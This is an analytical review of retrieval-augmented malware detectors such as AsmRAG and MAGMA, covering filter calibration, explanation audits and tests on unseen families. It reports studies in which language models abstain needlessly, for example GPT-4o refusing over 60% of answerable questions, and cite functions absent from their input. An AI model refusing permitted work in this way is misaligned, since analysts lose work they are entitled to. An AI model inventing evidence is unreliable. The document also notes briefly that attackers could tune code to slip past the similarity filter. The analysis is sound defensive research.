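Karbab built AsmRAG's index of library embeddings by compiling the libraries for two processor types at several optimisation levels. The index can also catch library versions that were not compiled in advance. However, AsmRAG has to embed every function before it can filter any, and embedding is its slowest step. capa checks about 100,000 functions per second against its signatures before the time-consuming analysis starts.

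It is also unclear how well the index suits Windows programs. Karbab's examples of indexed libraries include glibc, the standard C library on Linux, but Windows programs normally use Microsoft's C library. The index may include that library too, since Karbab gives only examples. If it doesn't, the filter misses the most common boilerplate in the programs it is meant to filter.

### AsmRAG's calibration

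To choose the filter threshold, Karbab assembled 2,500 manually verified library functions and 2,500 malicious functions. The malicious ones came from families known for encryption or networking, where confusion with library code is most likely. The sweep covered seven thresholds:

| Filter threshold | Filter precision | Malicious functions kept | Reduction of the knowledge base | F1 of the whole system |
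| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.887 | 91.2% | 41.2% | 0.923 |
| 0.85 | 0.931 | 94.8% | 35.7% | 0.941 |
| 0.90 | 0.968 | 97.4% | 29.4% | 0.954 |
| 0.92 | 0.981 | 98.6% | 26.8% | 0.958 |
| 0.95 (chosen) | 0.993 | 99.5% | 22.1% | 0.960 |
| 0.97 | 0.997 | 99.8% | 17.3% | 0.955 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.942 |

Filter precision is the share of discarded functions that are library code. With a high threshold, the filter keeps nearly all the malicious code but also most of the boilerplate. Lowering the threshold discards more of both, so F1 is highest at an intermediate threshold.

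The curve is fairly flat near its top. If Karbab measured F1 on the validation set of about 4,080 programs, moving from 0.92 to 0.95 makes a difference of roughly six programs, while 0.99 adds about 60 errors and 0.80 adds well over 100. An operator could pick any value from 0.90 to 0.97 with little loss in F1.

Karbab attributes the drop in F1 at 0.99 to library noise that dilutes the malicious signal, but dilution of the flagged share can explain only part of it. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 keeps 90.4% of the stored functions instead of 77.9%, which is 16% more. If a program grows by 16% and none of the added functions is flagged, its flagged share falls below the file threshold of 0.15 only if it was under 0.174 before. Few programs are that close to the threshold, since any file threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 kept F1 within 1% of the best, whereas here F1 fell by 1.8 points. The rest of the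 loss probably comes from flagged library functions or from programs with far more library code than average.

Even at the 0.99 setting, the filter removes almost a tenth of the store, so the sweep has no unfiltered run. The filter's total contribution is therefore unknown, though it is probably more than 1.8 points of F1.

Karbab also writes that the system removes the benign 98% of a typical malware sample, but most of that 98% is not library code, and the filter leaves it in place.

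### An inconsistency in the table

Suppose that filter precision and the share of malicious functions kept both come from the calibration set, as the description implies. The two columns then determine how many of the 2,500 library functions the filter caught:

library functions caught = malicious functions lost × precision / (1 − precision)

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, the filter removed 130 malicious functions (5.2%), so it removed 130 × 0.931 / 0.069 = 1,754 library functions. At 0.90 it removed 65 malicious functions, so it removed 65 × 0.968 / 0.032 = 1,966 library functions. The second count can't be higher than the first, because every function with a similarity above 0.90 also has one above 0.85. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because the published figures allow at most 1,785 library functions at 0.85 and at least 1,898 at 0.90.

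Karbab may have measured precision on a different sample, such as the functions that the filter removed from the store. In that case the two columns don't contradict each other, but they can't be combined. The overall pattern is believable, but until someone publishes the counts, the values are best treated as indicative rather than accurate to three decimal places.

The table also omits the share of library functions that the filter catches, which determines how much boilerplate remains. The same formula gives about 71% at the chosen threshold, or 60% to 84% allowing for rounding. If 71% is roughly right, more than a quarter of the known library functions get past the filter.

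### What a lost function costs

The loss of 0.5% of malicious functions at the chosen threshold sounds negligible, and for large malware it is. The effect on a program depends on how many malicious functions it has:

| Filter threshold | Chance of losing the only malicious function | Average number lost out of fifty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 8.8% | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.05 |

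If a program has 200 functions, 50 of them malicious and flagged, losing four or five of those 50 lowers the flagged share from 0.25 to about 0.23, and the verdict stays the same. A program that loses its only malicious function has no evidence left, so AsmRAG classifies it as benign.

A lax filter can do just as much harm when the program is small. With one flagged function, the share exceeds 0.15 only if at most six functions survive the filter. A downloader, a small program that fetches and starts a larger piece of malware, might have one malicious function and twenty library functions. The filter then has to remove at least fifteen library functions. If it catches 70%, it removes fourteen, the share is 1/7 ≈ 0.14, and the program is classified as benign.

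These figures are optimistic because they assume that losses are independent. If the filter removes a routine because it resembles library code, it is likely to remove the same routine from other members of the family. AsmRAG also applies the filter when it builds the store, so the stored copies are likely to be lost too. An average loss of 0.5% across all functions could therefore mean that the system keeps nearly everything from most families but loses the key routine of a few. Karbab gives no figures by family.

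The table doesn't show some losses. Ransomware can encrypt its victims' files with an ordinary copy of OpenSSL. The filter correctly discards that copy as library code, but the verdict then depends on the functions that search for files and call the encryption.

### MAGMA's selection of complex functions

MAGMA has no library index. To remove boilerplate, it relies on its limits on size and complexity and on keeping only five functions per program. The complexity measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function:

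complexity = jumps between blocks − blocks + 2

A block is a run of instructions without branches. Straight-line code is a single block, so its complexity is 1, and each if-statement or loop adds 1. Karbab gives the minimum as 2 in the text and 5 in the table of settings.

The explanation for MAGMA's misses depends on whether the filter's minimum complexity was 2 or 5. Karbab sorts the missed malware into minimal downloaders, which consist of one very simple function, and "fileless" stubs, whose payload exists only in memory, so the file on disk contains few functions to examine. According to the paper, the downloaders pass the complexity filter but lack the control flow that the embedding needs. That is plausible if the minimum was 2, since a routine that downloads a file, checks for success and runs it has a complexity of about 2. With a minimum of 5, the filter would have discarded the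 routine before the search.

Both types are programs with so little code that a single lost or uninformative function decides the outcome. Lowering the minimum would keep more of these functions, but very short functions often look alike even when they do different things, so the extra matches would be weak evidence.

The false alarms come from the opposite kind of program, which contains complex code like that found in malware. Encryption and compression routines, such as AES, zlib or LZ4, have dense branching that resembles packed malware, which hides its code by compressing it. Network diagnostic tools build their own packets through raw sockets, using code that overlaps with the routines malware uses to contact its operators. Some text-search engines generate code at run time that resembles self-modifying shellcode.

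MAGMA's selection rule probably adds to the false alarms on encryption and compression. Compression and encryption routines are among the most complex functions in many ordinary programs, so MAGMA might select five library functions from a backup tool and none of the tool's own. Ransomware contains similar routines, and the stored copies are labeled malicious. AsmRAG's index includes OpenSSL and zlib, so its filter should remove many of these functions before the vote. The filter would not reduce false alarms on network tools or programs that generate code, because the suspicious code there usually belongs to the program itself.

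Karbab also credits MAGMA's similarity threshold of 0.70 with removing library functions and boilerplate. The threshold cannot do this, because it removes distant matches, and shared library functions are among the closest.

The error types are based on very little data, probably about four false alarms and four misses. According to the caption, the table gives each type's share of the false alarms, but it doesn't include any shares.

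### One embedding model for filtering and detection

AsmRAG uses the same embedding model to recognise library code and to find malicious neighbours. This is simple, but a weakness in the model can affect both steps. Karbab acknowledges this and gives the example of a custom encryption routine that the model places close to OpenSSL's AES. The filter would discard the routine before the malware search. Karbab offers three mitigations.

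The calibration supports a cautious filter threshold, although 0.95 has the best F1, and a threshold meant only to protect malicious code would have been 0.97 or 0.99.

Another option is to build the library index only from verified open-source releases. This keeps malicious code out of the index but doesn't help when a malicious routine resembles OpenSSL.

Finally, Karbab argues that one wrong filtering decision won't badly affect the verdict because the vote requires agreement among many neighbours. But a discarded function never reaches the vote, so the verdict is protected only if the program has other flagged functions. A large program does, but a small downloader may not.

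Karbab says that the ablation results measure the remaining risk. They cover retrieval, thresholds, families and changes over time, but no experiment replaces the filter's embedding model or removes the filter. Attackers could also exploit the filter's dependence on that model. The model and the libraries are public, so a malware author can adjust a routine until its similarity to a library function exceeds 0.95, without querying AsmRAG.

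An independent check would limit the damage. A system could require an exact signature match before discarding a function outright. When only the embedding suggests library code, the system could also compare the function with known malware and keep it if the malicious match is closer. This would require the store to retain the functions it currently filters out, perhaps in a separate index.

Plohmann's toolkit, MCRIT, reduces the weight of common code instead of deleting it. It counts how many malware families contain a match for each function, and a match with only one family is stronger evidence than a match with most of them. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, a Google researcher pointed out code that an early version shared with another family, Contopee. Plohmann reconstructs the search for this shared code by looking for similar functions that occur in few families.

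Weighting matches by rarity can also mislead. An obscure but harmless library that only one stored family uses looks like that family's private code, and malicious code that many families copied from a leaked source would count for less. According to Plohmann, the remaining matches are for an analyst to assess.

### Boilerplate outside compiled Windows programs

Results from related tasks suggest that the benefit of filtering depends on where the errors come from. *LibDB* (2022) describes a tool that identifies the third-party libraries in a program. Standard library functions caused many of its false matches. Adding a filter based on the call graph, the record of which functions call which, clearly raised precision for every method tested and left recall about the same.

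By contrast, *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) found that removing well-known libraries made no significant difference to the false-positive rate. A logic bomb is malicious code that runs only when a condition is met, such as a certain date. Most of the false positives presumably came from the apps' own code.

The closest equivalent to AsmRAG's calibration comes from work on source code. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects malicious packages and repositories without a store of examples. It starts from sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a network connection, and keeps only the code connected to them.

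A pilot study tested the DeepSeek-V3 model on 250 malicious projects in five languages. The inputs were whole projects, only the files with sensitive operations, or short extracts cut by hand. In JavaScript, the published rates correspond to 7 misses among the 43 whole projects that fitted into the model's input, 7 among 48 sets of files and 1 among 50 extracts. In the other languages, the model missed at most one project at any setting. The extracts are a best case, because the people who cut them already knew which code was malicious. The pilot included no harmless projects, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

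The full evaluation included harmless projects and automatic extracts. On Python packages, giving the model extracts instead of whole files raised recall from 91.2% to 96.9% and lowered precision from 96.6% to 95.7%. With extracts, the model caught about 180 more malicious packages and raised about 36 more false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues found that cutting further made the results worse. On 500 samples, keeping whole functions gave an F1 of 94.2%. Keeping only the lines that affect the sensitive operation more than halved the text but reduced F1 to 86.5%. They suggest that the model needs the surrounding loops, variable definitions and comments to understand the code. Following calls for three steps gave a higher F1 (94.2%) than following them for one (91.0%) or five (92.0%).

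Starting from sensitive operations requires no library index, but it misses anything outside the examined source. MalTotal missed one case in which the source code only launched PowerShell, a Windows command tool, while the payload was in a separate script file.

Emails and logs also contain boilerplate, such as legal disclaimers and the fixed wording of log messages, but there seem to be no measurements like AsmRAG's for them. A rough calculation shows why this boilerplate could matter. Suppose an email's embedding is the sum of a disclaimer vector and a message vector, and that the vectors for unrelated texts are at right angles. If the disclaimer vector is twice as long as the message vector, two unrelated emails with the same disclaimer have a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. Real embedding models don't combine texts this simply, but a long shared footer can still dominate the embedding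 of a short message.

Copied footers could cause different errors depending on which emails the store contains. In the phishing-only store of Nicklas and colleagues, a genuine bank email could match a phishing email that copied the bank's footer. In the store of legitimate mail that Al Barwani and colleagues use, a phishing email with a copied company signature could resemble the stored emails. Removing footers before the search would reduce both errors, but it would also discard evidence when the footer itself is fake.

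## Audits of whether explanations match the evidence

An explanation of a threat verdict can fail in three ways. It can justify a wrong verdict. It can give invented reasons for a correct one, such as an encryption routine that the ransomware does not contain. It can also accurately describe a match that is irrelevant to the verdict. For example, if a compression routine gets through AsmRAG's library filter and matches a copy stored with a malware family, the language model may describe every instruction correctly, but the analyst learns nothing about whether the program is harmful.

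Some experiments that compare results with and without retrieval suggest that it can correct a wrong verdict when the store holds a fact the model lacks. Retrieval should also reduce invented reasons, because the model can read its evidence instead of recalling it, and a reader can check the explanation against that evidence. But retrieval can also return irrelevant matches, a problem that a model without a store doesn't have. Fixing this requires a better store or filter, or a model that flags irrelevant matches.

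### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues measured how much worse models without retrieval are at explaining why an app is malicious than at classifying it. They tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 230 malicious Android apps and 25 harmless ones. They broke down reports on the malware by security companies' analysts into short statements of an action, an object and a target, such as "steal, text messages, attacker's server". They then did the same with the models' explanations and counted the matches.

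The models confirmed 78% to 98% of the malicious apps as malicious, but their F1 on the evidence was only 7% to 30%. They also called 12% to 64% of the harmless apps malicious, so the high confirmation rates overstate how well they classify apps. A separate check of whether the cited functions existed in the input gave scores of 69% to 93%, so every model cited some functions that were not there. The evidence scores are probably slightly too low, because the 230 apps had only 62 reports between them. These often covered a whole family, so a report may describe behaviour that a particular app lacks.

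The researchers read 350 of the explanations and sorted the faulty ones by where the reasoning first went wrong. In 34% the model had missed the decisive evidence, in 24% it had found the evidence but not connected it, and in 36% it had named the wrong type of threat. Fewer than 3% claimed more than the evidence supported. An audit that only checks whether each stated claim is true will therefore miss the most common faults.

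Some models invented fewer functions when given more context. When the researchers removed the information about which functions call which, DeepSeek-R1's score for citing real functions fell from 90% to 75%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 69% to 53%. The other five models' scores changed by about three points or less.

### AsmRAG's claim-by-claim audit

Karbab audited 500 of AsmRAG's explanations, all for malicious programs in the test set. Each compares a program's anchor function with its "proof", the closest stored function from the same family. Karbab split the explanations into 2,148 separate claims, such as "uses ROR-13 hashing", and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge each claim against the assembly code of both functions. The judge had to cite specific instructions before choosing one of three labels:

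- Supported: direct inspection of the anchor confirms the claim, and the proof shows the same thing.
- Partially supported: the claim holds for the proof but is only weakly recoverable from the anchor.
- Unsupported: neither function bears the claim out.

| Type of claim | Claims | Supported | Partially supported | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanics (registers, constants, loops) | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
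| Structure (control flow, use of system functions) | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Purpose (role in the attack, contact with its operators) | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All, as published | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

The bottom row doesn't quite follow from the others. Weighting the three types by their counts gives 92.1%, 5.6% and 2.3%, a difference of about 20 claims that changes nothing important.

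With roughly four claims per explanation, an unsupported rate of 2.6% means that up to one explanation in nine contains an unsupported claim. The rate was higher for claims that a function contacts the attacker's server, and about one in fourteen of these had no support in either function. Such errors do more damage because an analyst can check a register or a constant in seconds, while a claim about server contact is harder to check and more likely to decide what happens next.

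The judge was not given the malware family or the name of the system that wrote the explanation. Karbab ran it three times and took the majority label. The runs agreed well, with a κ of 0.82 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). As with MAGMA's five runs, this shows that one model is consistent but does not show that it is correct.

A reverse engineer with 11 years of experience therefore labelled 200 of the claims independently. The expert and the judge disagreed on 19, and Karbab reports a κ of 0.81. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Nineteen disagreements mean 90.5% agreement, but two raters who each call 91% of claims supported would agree about 83.5% of the time by chance. That gives

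κ = (0.905 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835) ≈ 0.42

The sample would have needed a much larger share of doubtful claims than the full set to reach 0.81, but Karbab describes it as proportional across claim types.

Sixteen of the disagreements concerned the "partially supported" label, which is partly a matter of taste. The other three were between "supported" and "unsupported". Three in 200 is 1.5%, more than half the 2.6% rate of invention that the audit measured, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%.

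### The check against source code

Karbab also ran a check without a language model as judge. A script took 120 explanations of programs from a separate set, compiled from known source code, and searched the corresponding source file for every named algorithm or specific constant. Of 527 such references, 11 (2.1%) were missing from the source. Most of these were names that were too specific, such as "CRC-32" for a custom hash function.

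Karbab treats this rate as confirmation of the 2.6%, but the script checked names and constants and could not check claims about purpose, which made up most of the invented claims the judge found. The script also searched the whole source file, so a wrong claim about the anchor passes if the algorithm appears elsewhere in the program. It can also reject a correct claim, because a programmer can write a ROR-13 hash without naming it.

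### Showing the neighbour alone

AsmRAG could skip the language model and give the analyst the matching function directly. Karbab compared this option with the full system and with two standard ways of explaining conventional classifiers, SHAP and Grad-CAM. SHAP lists the features that contributed most to a prediction by EMBER, the classifier that works from whole-file statistics. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of the image that influenced ResNeXt+'s prediction.

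| Measure | SHAP on EMBER | Grad-CAM on ResNeXt+ | Neighbour alone | Full AsmRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points to a specific piece of code | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Names family-specific details | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Stable when the compiler settings change | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Retrieval alone does nearly all the work of pointing the analyst to the right place. The written explanation adds detail and stability, but the stability measure favours prose. It compares the constants, system functions and instructions mentioned for two compiled versions of the same program. A raw listing contains hundreds of instructions that change with the compiler, while a paragraph mentions a handful of things that don't. (The scores supposedly come from the 500 audited programs, but this measure needs pairs compiled from the same source, which only the separate set has.)

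None of the three measures tests whether an explanation is true. A raw listing contains no claims, so none can be invented, whereas the prose introduces the errors counted above. Karbab did not run a trial with analysts, which would be needed to show whether they work faster or better with the prose.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit does not include a comparison with explanations written without retrieval. GPT-OSS 20B, which writes the explanations, could have received only the anchor function, and the same judge could have scored the result. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the retrieved neighbour reduced invented claims, or by how much. Most of the accurate claims concern mechanics, which the model can read directly from the anchor without a neighbour.

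The rubric is also lenient about the error that retrieval is most likely to introduce, which is attributing features of the stored function to the suspicious one. For example, if only the stored function uses the RC4 cipher but the explanation says both do, the claim is not "unsupported" under the rubric, because it is true of the stored function. At worst it is "partially supported", a label that also covers logic that is present but disguised. If every partially supported claim were this kind of error, 8.9% of all claims and 18.4% of claims about purpose would misdescribe the program under investigation. The true rates must be lower.

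All 500 programs in Karbab's audit were malicious, and it measured only how faithful the explanations of correct verdicts were to the code the model was shown. Irrelevant matches do the most harm in false alarms, where an accurate description of shared code helps to classify a harmless program as malicious. AsmRAG produced roughly 60 to 90 false alarms in testing, depending on which of Karbab's figures one uses, and explanations of those would have been the most informative part of an audit.

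### ProveRAG and its missing information

An earlier system, *ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025), does include a comparison without retrieval. *ProveRAG* had GPT-4o mini explain how an attacker could exploit each of 482 critical software vulnerabilities and how to prevent it. All the vulnerabilities dated from 2024, after the model's training data ended. The same model then compared each answer with passages from public databases, labelled it accurate, hallucinated or incomplete, and quoted the evidence for its label.

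Without retrieval, the model judged 51 of its 482 answers on exploitation accurate and 400 hallucinated. With summaries of the database pages in the prompt, 476 were accurate. For advice on prevention, accurate answers rose from 29 to 379.

The gain from retrieval is large because the prompt without it contained only the vulnerability's catalogue number, and a model cannot infer the flaw from that number. A model used for malware analysis at least has the code to examine. Some of the 400 answers counted as hallucinations were also only vague. One said that "a flaw in the system" might allow unauthorised access, and the judge marked it as a hallucination because it did not mention the buffer overflow.

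ProveRAG's check is also coarser than AsmRAG's because it gives each answer a single label. One invented sentence among nine good ones either makes the whole answer fail or goes unrecorded. The same model also writes and judges the answers. When Fayyazi and colleagues added a commercial database with advice on each vulnerability, the number of accurate answers on prevention rose from 384 to 469, but they had given the new database to the judge as well.

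Retrieval may add little when the prompt already contains good evidence. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, retrieved documents barely changed the score of DeepSeek-R1's explanations (0.862 without them, 0.858 with either embedding model). But the score measures how closely the explanations resemble GPT-5.1's. It doesn't test faithfulness, since a correct and useful addition would lower it.

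### Models with too little evidence

A model could limit the harm from an irrelevant match by declining to use it, but AsmRAG's prompt does little to encourage this. The prompt is built around the question "Why is this function considered a variant of Family X?", which presupposes that the match is relevant. MAGMA allows its model to answer only "malicious" or "benign".

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Sufficient text can still be false, since the definition doesn't refer to the true answer.

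Retrieval made the tested models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is appropriate, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, all the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text, sometimes from memory and sometimes by luck, as on yes-or-no questions. Classifying something as malicious or benign is also a two-way choice, so a classifier can score fairly well on cases without sufficient evidence. Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised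 the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 percentage points.

Newer experiments differ mainly in how obvious the gap in the evidence is. When no text is retrieved, a plain instruction can be enough to make a model abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three models on 100 questions without supporting text, and none abstained until the prompt told them to. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. A hard-coded gate outside the model enforced abstention on at least 98 questions for each model.

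Instructions work much less well when the text is on topic but subtly flawed. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer and edited the accompanying text, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. The models had to refuse and name the right reason. The best of more than 30 models did so in 73.0% of cases with one document and 47.4% of cases with several. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help. GPT-4o rarely failed to refuse, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered.

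Excess caution creates extra work in security, because each refusal sends a case to an analyst. Models differ widely in how often they abstain needlessly. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining when the evidence was insufficient or contradictory, but it also abstained needlessly on 25.9% of the test items, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

The clinical test in *When Confidence Fails* (2026) is the closest to classification, because the model picks from a list. The researchers removed the correct answer from the options and added "insufficient information". Even the models that abstained most did so in fewer than 40% of cases, and otherwise they picked a wrong answer. Adding "uncertain" to MAGMA's two permitted answers would therefore be worthwhile, but it would probably catch only some of the cases in which the neighbours are useless.

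Irrelevant text can also make a model less likely to give the right answer, even when the text suggests no answer itself. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put unrelated sentences before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. If all other scores stay the same, a drop of 2.3 makes the right word about ten times less likely relative to its rivals. Stating that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6, only slightly more. These were small open models without instruction training, so the effect may differ in size in current products, but a poorly matched entry retrieved from a knowledge base is not necessarily harmless.

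One remedy is to compare the model's answer based on retrieved text with its answer from memory. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan made the small models abstain whenever the two answers conflicted. This cut the share of questions with misleading text that they answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also removed many correct answers. The remedy suits a threat classifier poorly because the store is meant to hold threats the model has never seen, and on those the two answers should conflict.

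Testing this directly on AsmRAG would take little extra work, because the 500 anchor functions already exist. Karbab could replace each proof with an unrelated function, or with a harmless one of equal similarity, and count how often the language model still explains the logic that the anchor and proof supposedly share. Running the same anchors without a proof would supply the missing baseline.

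## Tests on threats missing from the knowledge base

A knowledge base can fail to cover a threat in four ways. A later variant of a known family may differ too much from earlier variants to match them. A rare family may have too few entries to win a vote, and a new family has none. An entry can also be wrong, either from the start or because the facts have changed, as when a hijacked website returns to its owner. In the CloudTrail study by Adediran and colleagues, material missing from the knowledge base caused about a fifth of the errors. Most published tests cover later variants, and few cover new families.

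### Later variants of known families

AsmRAG's knowledge base holds only programs that first appeared before June 2022, while the test programs date from June 2023 to December 2024. Karbab sorted the test programs by date into four groups of equal size and measured detection F1 in each, without updating the store:

| Test programs first seen | AsmRAG | EMBER | ResNeXt+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
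| Jun–Sep 2023 | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| Oct 2023–Jan 2024 | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Feb–May 2024 | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.913 |
| Jun–Dec 2024 | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.898 |

AsmRAG lost 1.7 points, against 4.3 for EMBER and 3.4 for ResNeXt+. Karbab attributes the smaller loss to new variants keeping the logic of old ones even when their surface features change, which is plausible for these families. In relative terms, AsmRAG aged no better than ResNeXt+, since the shortfall from a perfect score grew by about half for both, from 0.032 to 0.049 for AsmRAG and from 0.068 to 0.102 for ResNeXt+.

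The split is puzzling because test programs make up 20% of the total, to the nearest program, in 16 of the 17 families (for example, 334 of 1,671 for Virlock and 286 of 1,431 for Neshta). Malware families come and go, so a single cutoff date should leave some with a much larger share of recent programs than others. SOREL-20M, one of the two sources of malware, dates from 2020, so none of its programs could be recent enough for the test. Karbab may have picked the VirusShare programs to even out the families. If the split was instead a random draw within each family, the store held programs from about the same time as some test programs, and the scores are too high. But the steady decline in all three systems suggests that date played some part.

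A separate experiment tested recompiled malware. Karbab took the source code of five families, including Zeus and Carberp, and compiled each into 30 programs using two compilers and five optimisation settings. These range from -O0, which translates the source almost literally, to -O3, which rearranges it heavily for speed. For each setting in turn, the store held the versions from the other four settings, and Karbab retrained the two baselines on the same material. The F1 scores were:

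| Setting left out of the store | AsmRAG | EMBER | ResNeXt+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -O0 (none) | 96.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| -O1 | 96.2% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| -O2 | 95.1% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| -O3 (aggressive) | 94.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% |
| -Os (small size) | 94.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% |

This is good evidence that the embeddings tolerate the changes a compiler makes. A new version of Zeus would be a harder test, because its author would also have changed the source code, and here the store held four other compilations of the same source.

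Recall may also be lower than the F1 scores. Karbab defines each test set as exactly the programs compiled at the missing setting, all of which are malicious. Without harmless programs there can be no false alarms, so precision is 100% and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). AsmRAG, with an F1 of 94.0%, would then have caught 88.7% of the malware, and EMBER, with 76.4%, would have caught 61.8%. If the test did include harmless programs and some were flagged, recall was higher.

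Karbab acknowledges that AsmRAG fails on programs protected with VMProtect or Themida unless another tool first undoes the protection. These tools translate a program's instructions into a private code, which an interpreter inside the program then runs. A disassembler therefore shows the interpreter but not the malicious logic. Even a well-known malware family is in effect missing from the knowledge base when it is protected this way.

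### Rare families

AsmRAG's weakest result is for FpuJunk, the rarest family, with an F1 of 0.706 on 12 test programs. This score measures how well AsmRAG named the family, not whether it detected the malware. AsmRAG correctly labeled 8 of the 12 programs, a recall of 0.667, but with so few programs the true recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The next rarest families, Parite and Muce, have about 455 programs each and scored 0.843 and 0.858. Every family with more than 1,000 programs scored at least 0.93.

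Rarity explains only part of the gap. Karbab found that most naming errors were confusions between Muce and Parite, which infect files in nearly the same way, or between Sality and Virtob, which share ancestry. When AsmRAG mistakes a Muce program for Parite, it still classifies the program as malicious. FpuJunk isn't extremely rare either, since the store would hold about 40 (70%) of its 57 programs, so a family that analysts have seen only once or twice would be a harder test.

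(The paper's overall F1 for naming families, 0.950, doesn't follow from its own table. The family scores average 0.938 when weighted by the number of test programs and 0.914 when not.)

### Entirely new families

All 17 families in AsmRAG's test are also in its knowledge base, so none of these results measures detection of a new family. Karbab could measure it by deleting every entry for one family, testing AsmRAG on that family's programs, restoring the entries and repeating this for the other 16. This would take little effort because the embedding model is off-the-shelf and wouldn't need retraining. The results would probably vary a lot between families. If Muce were deleted, its functions could still match Parite's routines, but functions from a family without relatives would mostly go unflagged, and AsmRAG's rule treats unflagged functions as harmless.

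The MAGMA paper makes stronger claims about novelty. In the introduction, Karbab reports a 4.2-point improvement in accuracy "against evasion attempts" and a 4.0-point reduction in the false-positive rate. Both numbers equal MAGMA's lead over MalConv on the ordinary test set (98.4% against 94.2% for accuracy, and 1.6% against 5.6% for false positives). None of the paper's six research questions concerns evasive or novel malware, so the only evidence on novel threats is the single LockBit case.

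The LockBit case may be more novel than Karbab presents it. LockBit is not one of the 17 families listed in the AsmRAG paper, and the family counts published for MAGMA's corpus match that list, so the store probably had no LockBit entries. MAGMA referred the program to an analyst, which is much better than MalConv's confident "benign", but one hand-picked case is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

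Research on network attacks comes closer to the missing experiment. In *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks*, Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage (2026) used a dataset of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices that covers 33 types of attack. They fine-tuned small language models on harmless traffic and 23 of the types. For the other ten, they put 700 labelled examples of each type in the knowledge base and tested on 300 more. The model received the three most similar examples with each query and named the right attack 42.63% of the time. Random guessing among the ten types would be right 10% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model was right 71% of the time on the types it was trained on.

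The paper calls this zero-shot detection of unseen attacks, but the attacks were missing only from the model's training data. The experiment measures how well new knowledge base entries can replace retraining, and here they did so only in part. A conventional classifier trained on the same 700 examples per type would be a useful comparison.

The survey *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to a true gap in the knowledge base. A language model with no special training acted as a firewall. For each network packet, it received the most similar payloads from a database of labelled attacks. Its weighted accuracy was up to 82% on known attacks and 62% on new kinds. If the model was choosing only between malicious and harmless, 62% is not far above guessing.

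A knowledge base can do much better on unfamiliar items when it describes behaviour instead of code. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PyGuard, which extracts 304 behavioural patterns from Python packages, such as reading system information, encoding it and sending it to a web address. PyGuard was 99.50% accurate on Python packages and 98.07% accurate on npm packages, which are in a different programming language. Attackers on both repositories do much the same things, so patterns from one cover most attacks on the other.

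### How much attackers reuse

A search can only match what attackers repeat. Ibiyo and colleagues, citing earlier work by Tereszkowski-Kaminski and others, write that attackers do not often reuse code in malicious Python packages, unlike people who write malware in C and C++. But the PyGuard team found only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code in 8,543 malicious Python packages, because attackers often release packages in batches with identical code. Both findings can be true if attackers copy their own code within a campaign but rarely copy from each other.

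The PyGuard counts give a rough upper limit on how many packages a store of exact code could catch. If each package contains one piece of malicious code, then 2,283 packages, or 27%, are the first appearance of their code, and the store cannot contain a match for them. The other 73% are repeats, which the store could catch if analysts added every new piece immediately. In practice they can't, because the packages in a batch often appear at about the same time.

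Reuse looks far greater at the level of behaviour. The distinct pieces of code contained 13,834 actions, such as opening a connection or decoding a string, but only 837 different ones. But harmless packages perform many of the same actions, so a match on a single action is weak evidence that a package is malicious. PyGuard therefore stores sequences of actions. Some sequences occur only in malicious code and others only in harmless code, and a language model has to interpret the ambiguous ones in context.

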